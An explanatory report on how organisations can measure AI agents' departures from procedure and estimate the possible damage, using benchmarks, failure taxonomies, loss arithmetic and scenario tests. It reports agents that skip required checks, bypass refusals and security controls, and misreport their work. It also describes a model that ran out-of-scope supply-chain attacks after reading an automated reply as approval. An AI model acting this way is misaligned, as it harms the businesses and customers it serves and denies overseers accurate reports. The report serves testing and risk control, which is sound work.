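Nandi and colleagues tested agents on 2,411 tasks from 13 business procedures, such as registering patients and classifying dangerous goods. The best combination of model and harness, Claude 4 Opus in a harness that alternates written reasoning with tool calls, averaged 72.4% correct. The best result on each procedure ranged from 100% for patient registration to 58% for background checks on business clients. Claude 4.5 Opus, a newer model, averaged only 68.3% in the same harness. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

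These scores measure whether the final answer is correct, not how the agent reached it. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) checked whether agents followed the procedure, using four models with publicly available weights in July and August 2026. They counted a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. They also compared giving the agent the whole procedure at once with giving it one step at a time, withholding the next step until the agent reported finishing the current one.

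| Model | Followed, whole text | Followed, one step at a time | Followed and correct, whole text | Followed and correct, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% |

The standard is lenient because it ignores the order of calls and what the agent did with the results. A refund run that skipped the warehouse check would pass. Under a stricter rule that required every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse when given one step at a time, though Schabert and Peters found no reliable list of the tools each task needs.

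Faults in the test also affect the scores. Schabert and Peters found that a tool in the warehouse-inspection procedure gave the wrong answer in 41% of cases even when the agent followed every step, and they excluded the procedure. If Nandi and colleagues' version had the same fault, a fully compliant agent would have scored about 59% on it, and the best agent in their results, which scored 69%, must have reached some correct answers without following the procedure.

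### Inability and choosing another route

A low score can mean that the agent couldn't carry out the procedure or that it did the task another way. The small model in the table could carry out the individual steps but often failed to combine them into the whole procedure, mostly, it seems, because it had trouble working from a long document. It followed the procedure far more often when it received one instruction at a time, and its accuracy in the runs where it did follow the procedure hardly changed.

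Kimi K2.5 followed the procedures in 95% of runs, but on the business-client checks it reached 48% of its correct answers without calling any of the prescribed verification tools. Across the four models, this share ranged from 31% to 49%. It fell to between 0% and 8% when the server released one step at a time, so the models could run the checks. They had instead inferred the answer from information they already had.

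Clearer procedures reduce misreadings but can make this kind of shortcut easier. Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures to name the exact tool for each step, state every threshold and cover unusual cases. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 60.8% to 82.6%, but the share of its correct answers reached without following the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. A shop that improved its refund procedure this way would see better results and might not notice that the agent had begun to skip checks.

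Two tests can help the shop tell whether the agent couldn't do the warehouse check, missed the rule, or knowingly skipped it. The shop can ask the agent to do only the check, to see whether it is able to. It can also ask the agent to list the steps that apply to an order before acting. If the agent can do the check and lists it, but then pays without doing it, it knowingly skipped the check. A simpler procedure or a better model may help an agent that can't do the check, but if the agent skips it, the shop needs a payment system that blocks payment until the check is recorded.

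### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* covers more kinds of failure than the laboratory tests but can't provide a failure rate. It draws on 163,487 posts about AI agents in eight Reddit communities from January 2025 to June 2026. A model classified 4,367 of these posts as describing a failure in how an agent handled delegated work. Some posts describe several failures, so there are 6,623 failure reports in total. The shares below are percentages of those reports.

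| Group | Reports | Share | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and resources | 1,921 | 29.0% | Running without progress 1,017; excessive cost 603; stopping too early 301 |
| Adherence | 1,778 | 26.8% | Violating an explicit instruction 863; leaving the expected course 763; unexpected plan 117; failing to adapt 35 |
| Misrepresentation | 1,148 | 17.3% | Of its actions 679; of its environment 213; of its tools 204; of its sources 52 |
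| Limits of autonomy | 1,037 | 15.7% | Work outside the task 498; consequential action without asking 276; bypassing security controls 88; needless requests for permission or input 81; leaving its role 52; unauthorized use of other agents 42 |
| Social behaviour | 449 | 6.8% | Overconfidence 237; agreeing against the evidence 90; flattery or excessive apology 89; overrating its own work 33 |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 127 | 1.9% | A single category |
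| Exposing information | 163 | 2.5% | A single category |

Needless requests for permission account for 81 reports (1.2%), while 276 describe agents that took a consequential action without asking. These counts don't establish that agents ask too seldom rather than too often. People are probably less likely to report an unnecessary question than a deleted folder, and those who rated needless requests in a follow-up survey considered them among the least serious failures. An organisation that makes its agent ask more often should still count the questions, because a supervisor who gets forty trivial ones a day may start approving everything.

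The survey also shows that the number of posts is a poor guide to people's experience. In it, 73 regular users of agents rated about five categories each, which gave each category 14 to 17 ratings. The ranking of categories by how often these users had met them was almost unrelated to the ranking by number of Reddit reports (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The classifier also adds some error. In a check against human labels, it was usually right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

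### Why the rates do not combine

These results can't be meaningfully averaged into one figure for how often agents depart from procedures, because the percentages measure different things. Zhang and colleagues count runs with an unauthorized action, Nandi and colleagues count correct answers, Schabert and Peters count runs with enough of the right tool calls, and *Babysitting AI Agents* counts complaints.

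Averaging within a single study can mislead too. In Kanchi's release experiment, agents took an unauthorized action in 156 of about 1,248 runs, or 12.5%. All 156 came from the 624 runs in which the menu mentioned interference, where the rate was 25%. The overall average therefore mostly reflects how many easy conditions the experimenter included.

For the same reason, none of these figures measures how often agents depart from procedures in actual use. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them, but this is true only if the user's tasks resemble theirs. Their tasks derive from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and each contains something chosen to push the agent to exceed its authorization. Most requests to a refund agent contain nothing like that. However, each run was limited to five minutes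 and 35 turns, so the test would miss departures that develop over hours or days.

Applying a test result to a particular workplace requires knowing how often the tested condition occurs there. Suppose the refund agent pays without a warehouse record in 20% of runs when the warehouse system is down and in 0.5% of runs when it is up. If the system is down for 2% of requests, 10,000 requests will produce about 89 unchecked payments, 40 during outages and 49 at other times. If it is down for 30% of requests, they will produce about 635.

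## How can the possible damage be estimated in advance?

To estimate losses from a departure rate, an organisation also has to know how much the agent could pay out, delete or disclose in each departure. It can work out much of this before the agent's first run, because these amounts depend on permissions, speeds and response times that already exist.

### Listing what the agent can reach

Engineers call the extent of the possible damage the blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines it as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorization decision. The blast radius depends on the agent's effective capabilities, which are everything it can do through its credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools and delegated tokens, and through any service that will act on its behalf.

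Jarmak's example matches the PocketOS deletion. One credential reached both the live database and its backups, so a single mistake could take out both.

An organisation can estimate the blast radius in six steps:

1. List every effective capability, including any that nobody meant to grant.
2. Find the most harmful action that each one allows.
3. Record who would bear the harm.
4. Record how fast the agent could repeat the action.
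5. Record how long people would need to notice and stop it.
6. Record what the organisation could recover afterwards.

For the refund agent, part of the inventory might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Capability | Worst action | Who bears the harm | Speed | Time to stop | What the shop can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment key | Refund $5,000 for goods that never came back | The shop | 20 a minute | 30 minutes | Whatever the recipients agree to repay |
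| Reading orders and sending email | Send customers' names, addresses and purchases to strangers | Customers | 60 a minute | 30 minutes | Nothing, once someone has read the email |
| Writing to the refund log | Erase old entries, so that refunded orders look unpaid | The shop | The whole log in one call | Stopping comes too late | The log, from last night's copy |

The second row combines two capabilities because neither is very dangerous without the other. Huang and Zhou (2026) warn in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together, so an inventory that treats each tool separately will miss some of the worst outcomes.

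A list of the agent's tools will also miss indirect access. Suppose the shop's agent can schedule sales reports, and the reporting service runs under the manager's login, which can also change payment settings. The list would show the reports but not the possible access to payment settings. Jarmak therefore recommends following each delegation to its end, through roles the agent could assume, stored administrator tokens it could retrieve, and helper services that accept its requests.

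The shop can check the inventory by experiment. Jarmak suggests using the agent's ordinary identity to attempt something it should not be able to do, and counting the test as passed only if the enforcing system, such as the payment service, refuses. If the agent can obtain extra rights for a particular action, the tester also confirms that this action works and that neighbouring destructive ones still fail. The tests need repeating after each change to a role or tool, because the change can invalidate the results. Jarmak says the direct evidence for these containment practices consists of incident reports and accounts from single organisations, with no controlled comparisons. But these tests don't depend on that evidence, because the tester can see directly whether the payment service rejects the request.

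### The most the agent could lose before someone stops it

The refund agent's key has no limit of its own, but the payment service rejects any single refund above $5,000 and accepts at most 20 refunds a minute. The shop needs 30 minutes to notice a stream of wrong payments and disable the key. These figures are invented too. The shop's exposure is the largest loss per action, multiplied by the number of actions per minute and the minutes until someone stops the agent:

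$5,000 × 20 × 30 = $3,000,000

A manager who looked only at the procedure's $200 limit would calculate $200 × 20 × 30, or $120,000, and underestimate the exposure by a factor of 25.

The $3 million is an upper bound, and further checks may lower it. If the payment account holds $400,000 and cannot be overdrawn, the shop can lose at most that amount. If the payment service blocks refunds larger than the original payment, and the shop's 600 largest recent orders average $300, the agent could pay out at most $180,000 in 30 minutes. The shop should confirm such limits with the payment service before relying on them, since PocketOS had misjudged what its token could do.

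The shop can reduce the result by reducing any of the factors multiplied together. Stopping the agent in three minutes instead of 30 would cut the exposure to $300,000, and capping each payment made with the key at $200 would cut it to $120,000. Requiring approval also limits the blast radius in Jarmak's sense. If the service required a supervisor's approval after every 20 payments, the agent could lose at most $100,000 before the next decision, however slowly the shop reacted.

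Responding quickly does not help when a single action does all the damage. The PocketOS agent needed only one request, and nobody could have stopped it in nine seconds. The possible damage from such an action is the value of everything it can destroy, minus whatever the organisation can restore.

### The average loss over many runs

Expected loss takes account of how rarely things go wrong. Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 runs a day, one run in 10,000 contains a harmful departure, and such a departure costs $50,000 on average. The expected loss is then:

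1,000 × 1/10,000 × $50,000 = $5,000 a day

The rate of one in 10,000 is invented and counts only departures that cause a loss, so it can't be compared with the much higher rates in tests that pushed agents to overstep. At this rate, a harmful departure happens about once every ten days, and the shop loses about $1.8 million in an average year.

The $3 million exposure is how much the shop could lose in one incident, regardless of how often the agent goes wrong, so it helps in judging whether the shop could survive one. The expected loss of $5,000 a day is the average cost of departures over a long period. The shop can use it to decide how much to spend on preventing them, but it is a poor guide to how bad any one incident will be.

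Two shops with the same expected loss can face very different risks. In shop A, every harmful departure costs $50,000. In shop B, 59 out of 60 harmful departures cost a few dollars each, and the remaining one costs $3 million. Both shops lose about $5,000 a day on average, but shop B has about a 46% chance of at least one $3 million loss in a year, while shop A has no chance of one.

Shop B is also likely to underestimate its mean loss. In a 30-day trial it would see about three harmful departures, and there is a 95% chance that none of them would be the expensive kind. It would then estimate a mean loss of a few dollars from its records. Real losses may well be this uneven. Jarmak cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which 90.5% of the episodes where an agent acted against the developer's wishes wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible harm.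 That study could count only problems that developers noticed and corrected, so it can't show how much harm the unnoticed ones did.

Neither calculation measures a loss of privacy. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a calendar agent whose user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the appointment. No money is transferred, and the disclosure cannot be undone.

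Injury is also easy to leave out of an estimate. If a customer returns a kettle because it gave her an electric shock, an agent that refunds $60 and tells nobody about the fault leaves the same model on sale. The financial record shows a correct refund. The shop could put a price on an injury or a disclosed address and add it to the total, but the total would hide that customers bear this harm and never agreed to the risk. It is better to record these harms separately, by the number of people affected and what could happen to them.

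### Rating failures one by one

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older engineering method, starts from how each part of a process can fail, whereas the inventory starts from what the agent can do. As *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes it, analysts list a system's functions, the ways each function can fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. They then rate each failure's severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to notice), multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, and propose countermeasures.

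For AI agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds failures in planning and action to the list, alongside faults such as tool timeouts. The refund agent could pay twice if the first payment goes through but the tool times out before confirming it. The ratings in the table below are invented and run from 1 to 10, where 10 means most severe, most likely or hardest to detect.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
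|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a customer's address to someone else | 7 | 3 | 9 | 189 |
| Pays without checking the warehouse record | 4 | 6 | 6 | 144 |
| Pays a stream of $5,000 refunds | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Omits the entry in the refund log | 2 | 6 | 5 | 60 |
| Pays twice after a timeout | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |

The stream of refunds could cost $3 million and the missing log entry takes a clerk a minute, yet they get the same score. This happens because the score multiplies ordinal ratings, which only put things in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times as bad. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplication has no defined meaning for such numbers, which are really labels. Writing "high" and "moderate" as 3 and 2 only makes multiplying them look reasonable.

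The scores can be badly misleading. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), which deals with IT security, gives realistic scales on which two scenarios have the same score although their risks differ by a factor of almost 1,000. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) notes that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as scores, and that a score of 120 can arise in 24 different ways. Even the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies the method to radiotherapy, acknowledges that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk, particularly for failures that are severe but rare.

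Krisper also objects to the detection rating, because making a hazard easier to detect lowers the score without reducing the hazard. The objection holds for the disclosed address, since noticing the email afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure, but not for the refunds, where noticing after three minutes instead of 30 would save $2.7 million. The rating therefore makes sense only if detection comes early enough for someone to limit the harm.

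One alternative is to drop the product and assign a response to each level of severity. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMEA this way to sort problems in an agent system that carries out an audit procedure. It replaces detection with exposure, meaning how widely and for how long a failure has effects. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing, and a critical one requires a person to review the result before anyone relies on it. Staff check marginal failures by sampling, and software deals with negligible ones. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, these rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automated tracking.

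That saves reviewers a lot of time, but the experiment doesn't show that the right findings reached them. Boston and colleagues planted errors in the documents for some runs, and their monitors could not distinguish these runs from clean ones because faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked the difference. Severity levels can only direct reviewers to problems that have already been detected.

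Making the list would still help the shop because it makes someone ask what happens after a timeout. The shop can then replace the ratings with estimates in dollars, payments per day and minutes to discovery, which it can validly multiply.

### Asking when an action becomes unsafe

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes FMEA as focusing on how individual components fail. The calendar agent shows the limit of that approach. Its tools for reading events and sending email both worked as designed, and the harm came from using them together in the wrong context. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for such problems by treating safety as a matter of control.

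The analysis begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines hazards as system states that lead to losses under worst-case conditions, and inverts each hazard to get a constraint. In the shop, one hazard is that the payment service pays for goods the shop has not received, so the constraint is that it must never do so.

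The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The supervisor directs the agent, the agent directs the payment service, and the warehouse system reports which parcels have arrived. For each command, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. It lists four ways this can happen, and the table applies them to refunds.

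| How the action can be unsafe | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The agent omits it | It never pays a customer whose goods have arrived. |
| The agent takes it | It pays for a parcel that the warehouse has not received. |
| The timing or order is wrong | It pays after the customer's bank has already reversed the charge, so the customer gets the money twice. |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps working through the refund queue after the supervisor has ended the session. |

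The last row applies only to actions that continue over time. A single payment is over as soon as the agent makes it, so the action in the example is work on the whole queue.

The method covers the supervisor's commands in the same way, which is where it adds most to the inventory. The supervisor may fail to send a stop command, send it too late, or send it and find that nothing happens. The *Handbook* distinguishes control from obedience, so an analyst doesn't assume that a command will take effect. Summer Yue's three messages to her agent, for example, had no effect.

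Next, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might occur. The cause is often missing or false feedback. The agent might pay too early because it misreads a warehouse code, or the supervisor might stop it too late because the only sign of trouble is a falling account balance. Suppose that 20 of the shop's 30 minutes pass before anyone looks at the balance, finding someone with the right to disable the key takes another six, and disabling it takes the last four. An alert after 40 refunds in two minutes would save most of the first 20 minutes, while a faster way to disable the key could save at most four.

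Doshi and colleagues used the method to write enforceable rules for the calendar agent. They listed the people affected and what each of them values, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for the other attendees, and counted failures to provide those things as losses. From these they derived the rules that an email must exclude any information private to the user and that every change to an event must be followed by one email to each attendee. The second rule covers an omission, which an analyst who thought only about harmful actions could easily miss.

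Doshi and colleagues then built a formal model of the agent and its tools and used a program to search all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and useful sequences were still possible. This is strong evidence about the model but weaker evidence about a working calendar, because the result assumes that every piece of data has the right privacy label, and they had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls.

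### Worst case or average

*RL-STPA* (2026) points out that STPA is a worst-case method. It lists things that must not happen without estimating how likely they are. Expected loss, by contrast, weights each outcome by its probability.

It makes sense to set limits by the worst case partly because nobody knows the probabilities for a new agent. The shop can look up the $5,000 limit and time its staff in a drill, but it would need months of records to support a rate of one in 10,000, and a new model or a reworded prompt would make those records less relevant. Departures may also come in clusters. When the warehouse system fails, every run during the outage meets the same obstacle, so a calculation that treats runs as independent will understate how bad the worst days are. Doshi and colleagues add that even an unlikely leak of customer data or medical records may be unacceptable, and prefer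 rules that block such leaks to methods that only make them rarer.

Worst cases are a poor guide to small losses that happen often, though. Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox, in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military risk matrix gives the weekly leak the higher priority because each spill is worse, but the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. Nearly every capability also has a terrible worst case. An agent that can send email could in principle offend the shop's main supplier or agree to a ruinous contract, and a shop that banned every such capability would have no usable agent. Expected loss at least lets the shop compare what a check costs with what it saves. A check that costs $200 a day and prevents half of the $5,000 expected loss is plainly worth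 having.

Krisper proposes keeping the probabilities without reducing them to an average. Analysts estimate a plausible range for each input, simulate many possible years, and plot the chance that losses exceed each amount. The curve would distinguish shop B, with its 46% chance of a $3 million loss, from shop A. This method is the most informative of these when good data exist. When they don't, the 46% is only as reliable as the guess that one in 60 harmful departures is the expensive kind.

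It makes sense for most organisations deploying a new agent to start with the worst case, because they can check the inputs immediately. If the shop has $500,000 in reserve, an exposure of $3 million is too high at any plausible departure rate, and the shop should lower the payment limit or the stopping time before debating probabilities. The same applies to serious harm to customers. Expected loss can then help in choosing among the remaining measures.

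### Singapore's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's official guidance for companies that deploy agents, treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. The May 2026 version, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists factors that affect each, but in words rather than numbers. The government launched the framework in January 2026, and the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises.

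The framework treats access mainly as a factor in impact. This includes whether an agent can see sensitive data, reach external systems, change data or only read it, and use a few defined tools or many. Access to external systems also counts towards likelihood, because it exposes the agent to untrusted content. Reversibility counts towards impact, and according to the framework, a change may be hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The framework counts autonomy towards likelihood because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure. Task complexity and the number of interacting agents also raise the likelihood of error.

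By these criteria the refund agent has a high impact, because it reads customer data and makes payments, which the framework gives as an example of an irreversible action. The agent's written procedure may reduce the likelihood of harm less than the criteria suggest, since the agents in Schabert and Peters's tests also had written procedures and still skipped prescribed checks. The framework partly corrects for this by recommending access controls rather than prompt instructions, and extra monitoring or human review where limits are less reliable. Under the framework, organisations should also judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but it doesn't weight its factors, so two careful companies could reach different answers about the same agent.

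In one of the framework's case studies, the business-software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether the company could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort requests into three tiers, which determine what its AI agent may do. The agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer. In the middle tier (30%), it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. It doesn't handle the highest tier (10%), which includes changes to live systems and security settings.

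The lowest tier includes password resets and access requests. The case study describes both as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. Dayos audits a sample of these decisions every two weeks, so an employee wrongly given access to salary records could read them for two weeks or longer, and withdrawing the access would not undo that. The agent asks the user to confirm its proposal before it acts, but an employee who has asked for access has little reason to object to getting too much.

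## What can scenario tests show, and what can they miss?

An organisation can use an agent's permissions and speed to work out how much harm it could do, but has to run the agent to learn what it does when a record is missing or a system is down. A scenario test does this in an environment built for the purpose. One bad run is enough to show that the agent can depart from procedure, but it takes hundreds or thousands of runs, in conditions close to those of the real work, to show that it rarely does.

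### Building a test

The shop could start by testing the warehouse check in its refund procedure. The tester deliberately makes the warehouse system return an error, a technique called error injection. An outage is a good test because outages happen in ordinary business and the agent can still pay the refund.

The environment has to look real to the agent while keeping every effect inside the test. The shop can supply a copy of its order database with the names and addresses changed, a payment service that records refunds without moving money, and an email tool that stores messages instead of sending them. The test should use the model, harness and prompt the shop plans to deploy, because changing any of them can change the result.

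The test also needs to give the agent a way to comply, because otherwise the shop would learn only what the agent does when every choice is bad. Someone plays the supervisor and answers the agent's questions, and a run that ends with the request waiting for the supervisor counts as a success.

Before the first run, the shop writes down what counts as a violation, such as the agent paying for any order without having seen its warehouse record. The shop also has to decide whether it counts as a violation if the agent checks the courier's delivery record instead. A tester who decides this after reading the runs may be swayed by how reasonable the agent's explanation sounds.

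For each run, the tester keeps the tool calls, the final state of the payment account and the agent's report. If the agent reports a warehouse check that doesn't appear in the tool calls, that counts as a second failure. The tester should also record whether the agent encountered the error, because an agent that finds an earlier refund may stop before it needs the warehouse record, and that run doesn't show how it handles an outage.

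Finally, the tester repeats the runs and compares them with runs of the same requests without the outage. Suppose the agent makes 12 unchecked payments in 50 runs with the outage. If it makes none in 50 runs without the outage, the shop needs a better rule for outages. If it makes nine, the agent also skips the check on ordinary days, and a rule for outages would fix little.

### Seven ordinary errors

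The largest published test of this kind covers general computer work. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and injected one of seven errors. Their software did this by intercepting the agent's file and network requests, while almost everything else worked normally. They define a "meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows an ordinary error, with no attacker involved.

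The table adds up the medium- and high-severity behaviours they counted for one model, GPT-5, in four harnesses. A run could contain several.

| Task | Injected error | Behaviours | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a local file | The file does not exist | 132 | 72 |
| Run a program | A component it needs does not exist | 6 | 72 |
| Summarise a local file | The agent lacks permission to read it | 151 | 72 |
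| Read a protected file | Reading it requires administrator rights | 210 | 72 |
| Open a file on a named person's website | The page does not exist | 464 | 480 |
| Find details on a web page | The page loads without the details | 4 | 72 |
| Open an online file | The site refuses because of too many requests | 141 | 72 |

The behaviours fall into 13 categories. Agents searched through unrelated files or websites, used administrator rights to get past a refusal, switched off connection security checks, or emailed strangers to ask for the missing file. Other categories include disclosing private content and making false claims in the final report.

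The number of such behaviours varied widely with the type of error. An incomplete web page led to four in 72 runs, while a protected file led to almost three per run. A tester who had tried only incomplete pages and missing components would have concluded that GPT-5 handles errors well.

Across all models, 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors (64.9%) contained at least one medium- or high-severity behaviour. Jha and colleagues graded 406 runs without errors the same way and found one medium-severity behaviour and no high-severity ones. They included only error-free runs in which the agent succeeded, which probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. But the gap is so large that the errors almost certainly triggered most of the behaviour.

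In their final reports, agents disclosed only 51% of their serious behaviours. Some of the rest were plans or attempts that did not succeed, but 41% of the behaviours that agents carried out successfully also went unreported. In one run, the data file an agent needed did not exist. The agent analysed an unrelated web page instead and reported its findings as if it had recovered the data. Anyone who read only that report would have counted the run as a success.

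### How far the 64.9% applies elsewhere

Several features of the experiment limit what an organisation can conclude from this figure. The first is how much access the agents had. Three of the five harnesses gave them full access to files and a command line, which Jha and colleagues defend on the grounds that many people use these tools that way. The refund agent has only a handful of specific tools, so it could not commit most of the 13 behaviours. It could still respond to an error by skipping a check and paying the refund, but this experiment did not measure that.

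The severity categories are broad. Medium severity means a risk that is more than negligible, and high severity means a substantial consequence for privacy, security, safety or people outside the task. The 64.9% figure counts both and includes behaviour that an agent only planned, so it does not measure how often agents cause harm. Some labels are also open to dispute. For example, a user who asks for a protected file on a machine where the agent has administrator rights may well expect it to use those rights.

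The overall figure also depends on how many runs each model and error contributed. GPT-5 accounts for 912 of the 2,000 runs. Five other OpenAI models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 each had far fewer, and Claude Opus 4.8 appeared only in a pilot of 80. All the models showed some of the behaviour, so it is not peculiar to GPT-5. But the other samples are too small to show much about which company's models are safer, and most of these models are now several generations old. Among the OpenAI models, five of the 13 behaviours became more common as capability increased, including searching unrelated files and getting round a website's refusal. Newer models may therefore not be better in this respect, although Jha and colleagues consider their evidence for the trend limited.

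The model GPT-5.4 mini graded the runs. After the researchers rewrote their severity guidance, experts agreed with the model's behaviour labels in 96.5% of 260 cases and with its severity ratings in 89.2%. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reread 150 of the runs graded as meltdowns and agreed with the grade in 82% of them. If Gemini was right every time, the true share of runs with meltdowns would still be about 53%, so grading errors could change the figure noticeably without changing the conclusion.

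### What different tests count

Two other tests from 2026 deal with office work, and they judge runs by different evidence. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built *ClawsBench*, which simulates Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. They recorded how the real services respond and corrected the simulations where they differed. An agent works on 44 tasks, 24 of which contain a way to do harm, such as sending salary data to an outsider or deleting protected emails. A program judges each run by comparing the databases before and after it.

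In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) made 328 cases by planting an attacker's instructions in 76 office tasks. They specified in advance which actions, file changes or outgoing messages would count as unsafe, and judged separately whether the agent completed the task.

| Test | Pressure on the agent | Evidence for the verdict | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Ordinary errors | A model reads the record of the run | 64.9% |
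| Li and colleagues | Sensitive or misleading items, some from attackers | Database contents before and after | 7% to 33%, depending on the agent |
| Zhou and colleagues | An attacker's instructions | Actions, messages, files and service records | 68.0% |

The first and last percentages are close by coincidence, since one test had no attacker and the other had an attacker in every case.

Comparing databases gives the same result every time and doesn't need a model's judgement, but it can detect only what the agent changed. If the refund agent refunds a kettle without checking the warehouse record, and the kettle did arrive, the databases end up the same as after a proper refund. The same is true if the agent pays first and checks afterwards. To detect skipped or reordered steps, the shop also needs the record of tool calls.

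Li and colleagues score the 24 safety tasks from −1 to 1, with 0 for an agent that does nothing, so an idle agent doesn't look as good as a useful one. An average score can still hide harm, because one perfect run and one disastrous run average 0, the same as two runs in which nothing happens. They therefore also report how often agents took unsafe actions. In the harness where they tested all six models, the best five completed 53% to 63% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 7% to 23% of runs. The more successful models were not consistently safer or less safe.

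Completing the task was an even worse guide to safety in Zhou and colleagues' tests. In 4,344 (97%) of the 4,461 unsafe runs, the agent also produced the work the user had asked for. But the researchers tried each case only once with each agent, so their results don't show how reliably an agent repeats a given failure.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. In September 2026 it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated cybersecurity exercise. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The software was outside the exercise's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs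 and GPT-5.5 in none.

The 29.2% shows a large difference between models under the same conditions. It does not estimate how often the released product would behave this way, because AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block attacks, and the exercise called for hacking skills. It is an even weaker guide to how often an agent that answers customers would do so. AISI reduced the problem by rewriting the instructions to put only the listed local systems in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets elsewhere.

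GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Because the reply neither granted nor refused permission, it is harder to compare Astra with the other models. Tests that simulate a supervisor should have the supervisor answer yes or no, and should include cases where the answer is no.

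The zero for GPT-5.5 applies only to this exercise. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI had found in July that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks attempted something out of scope or prohibited at least some of the time.

### What no failures in 300 runs means

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 test runs without a violation. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

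(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

An agent that fails in 1% of runs would still pass this test about one time in 20, and at the shop's 1,000 runs a day it would fail an average of ten times a day. When no run in a test fails, a common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 1,000 runs |
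|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The bound is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, so the actual rate may be far lower. But the shop's expected loss of $5,000 a day assumed only one harmful departure in 10,000 runs, and an agent with that rate has a 97% chance of passing a 300-run test. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 runs without a harmful departure. Jha and colleagues paid an average of 45 cents per GPT-5 run. At that price, the 30,000 runs would cost about $13,500, which is less than three days of the expected loss.

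Large tests can reveal rare failures that smaller tests would probably miss. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by a security company, mentions a simulation that produced 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks. In one flagged case, the model extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. If each flag came from a different task, the rate was about one in 1,600, and a test of 300 runs would have had an 83% chance of producing no flags.

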